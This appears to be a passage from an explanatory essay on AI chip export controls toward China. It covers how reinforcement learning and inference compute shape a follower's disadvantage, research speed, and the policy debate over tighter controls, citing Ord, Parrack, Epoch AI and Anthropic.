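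The follower's need for a strong base model is a more solid reason. In both the chess and maths experiments, better pretraining raised the score after RL and the slope. A company can avoid pretraining its own base model by downloading an open one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and Nvidia did with Llama 3.1.

This works less well for a whole country, because somebody still has to pretrain the open models. Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, itself rents chips abroad. If controls slow Moonshot's pretraining, they also slow every developer that builds on its models. Chinese developers could use American open models instead, but that would close the gap only if those models were as good as the leaders' private ones.

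Experiments, which took most of the Olmo team's RL GPU-hours, add to the compute a follower needs. Epoch AI points out that if developers must keep running many trials to find the right problems and rewards, reasoning models may not scale as far as the final runs suggest. It also expects this overhead to shrink somewhat as the methods mature. Followers can skip some of these trials by reading other developers' papers, but published settings may still fail on a new model, as GSPO's did on Meta's.

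### Using the model

Deployment compute, which is used to run a finished model, may be an even better target for denial than training compute, because a developer needs it for every answer the model gives.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's inference chips and needs three times as much compute per answer because it did a tenth as much RL. It can produce only a thirtieth as many answers of the same quality. If it needs 100 times as much compute per answer, like the follower short of both pretraining and RL, it can produce a thousandth as many. Such a follower might match the leader in a published test and still be unable to offer the same model to many customers.

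Ord's essay describes how this changes the value of a new model. After training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. If each copy needs 100 times more inference compute, the developer can run only 1% as many. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human labour for a while. A country with few chips could then have such a system without being able to use it widely.

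Ord also expects stolen or downloaded model weights to become somewhat less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay to run the model. That makes chip controls more important relative to keeping weights secret. Chip controls also have an advantage over rules based on training compute, such as the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Such thresholds don't cover the compute people later use to run a model, while chip controls restrict both training and use.

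Denying compute is much less effective against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord's example is someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who could use a weaker model and let it reason for much longer. Deployment also doesn't require a single huge data centre, so it is probably harder for officials to find than a large pretraining run.

A given capability also gets cheaper to run, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a follower makes up a thirtyfold disadvantage in about one and a half to two years. That may be enough if the follower only wants a certain capability, such as a reliable coding assistant. But it doesn't close the gap in how much AI each side can use, because the leader's costs fall too.

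Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers this gap the main American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so even if both had equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The ratio could rise to 17 if China used half its compute for research and one American lab matched that amount. Counting China's total compute as one unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5. This advantage depends on American companies and the government using the remaining compute well, and some of it belongs to companies with other plans.

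### The speed of research

Developers also use compute to find out what to train next. In a second scenario Ord considers, most of the extra inference takes place inside the lab during training. A model reasons at length to produce better answers than it could give quickly, and the developer trains a new model to give those answers directly, then repeats the process with the new model. Ord thinks this could speed up progress considerably, or could turn out to be a way of reviving pretraining. Governments would also know less about the most advanced models, since the inference happens before any release.

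A follower with a tenth of the chips could do only a tenth as much of this work at the same efficiency, but its research would slow by less than a factor of ten. Researchers often need one result before they can plan the next test, so running more experiments in parallel doesn't speed up progress proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times faster when the two labs' AI is equally capable. In that estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a tenfold advantage would make research about three times faster.

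Even with a 1.9-fold difference in pace, the leader would make as much progress in a year as the follower would in almost 23 months, so the gap would grow by nearly 11 months if the follower couldn't copy anything. The gap between American and Chinese models has not grown nearly that fast since 2025. The follower has been able to copy much through papers, open models and distillation, and compute may also have sped up research by less than Parrack estimates.

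The estimate should become more relevant as AI does more of the research. Compute then runs the AI researchers as well as the experiments, so denying chips reduces both. A small gap in test scores today could then be a poor guide to how far apart the two sides will be in a few years.

### The dispute over tighter controls

People who favour tighter controls put most weight on this last possibility. Amodei argued in 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, he argued, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic, his company, later described one scenario for 2028 in which democracies have a commanding lead and another in which China stays close to the frontier. The company thinks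 democracies can achieve the first by tightening limits on compute, disrupting distillation and adopting AI faster. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in that outcome.

Supporters of tighter controls also cite safety. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that if AI-driven research is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Parrack makes a related case for slower development, arguing that a large compute lead lets American labs spend more on safety and security. His argument would be much weaker if chip controls failed.

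Opponents, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect AI research by AI to be part of ordinary progress, with no decisive moment to win. They would rather keep China dependent on American compute, which brings in revenue and might give the United States influence. Brookings adds that China will eventually make its own leading chips, and will then have plenty of compute as well as the efficient methods it developed when compute was scarce. Those methods may give it only a small advantage, since American developers can read about many of them.

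The growth of RL adds a new argument on each side of this question. Chinese chips will probably be good enough for rollouts before they are good enough for frontier pretraining, so a larger RL share could make it easier for China to do without Nvidia. But rollouts, customers and AI researchers together need an enormous number of chips. China's ability to make that many is the main uncertainty in Rhodium's estimates for 2030.
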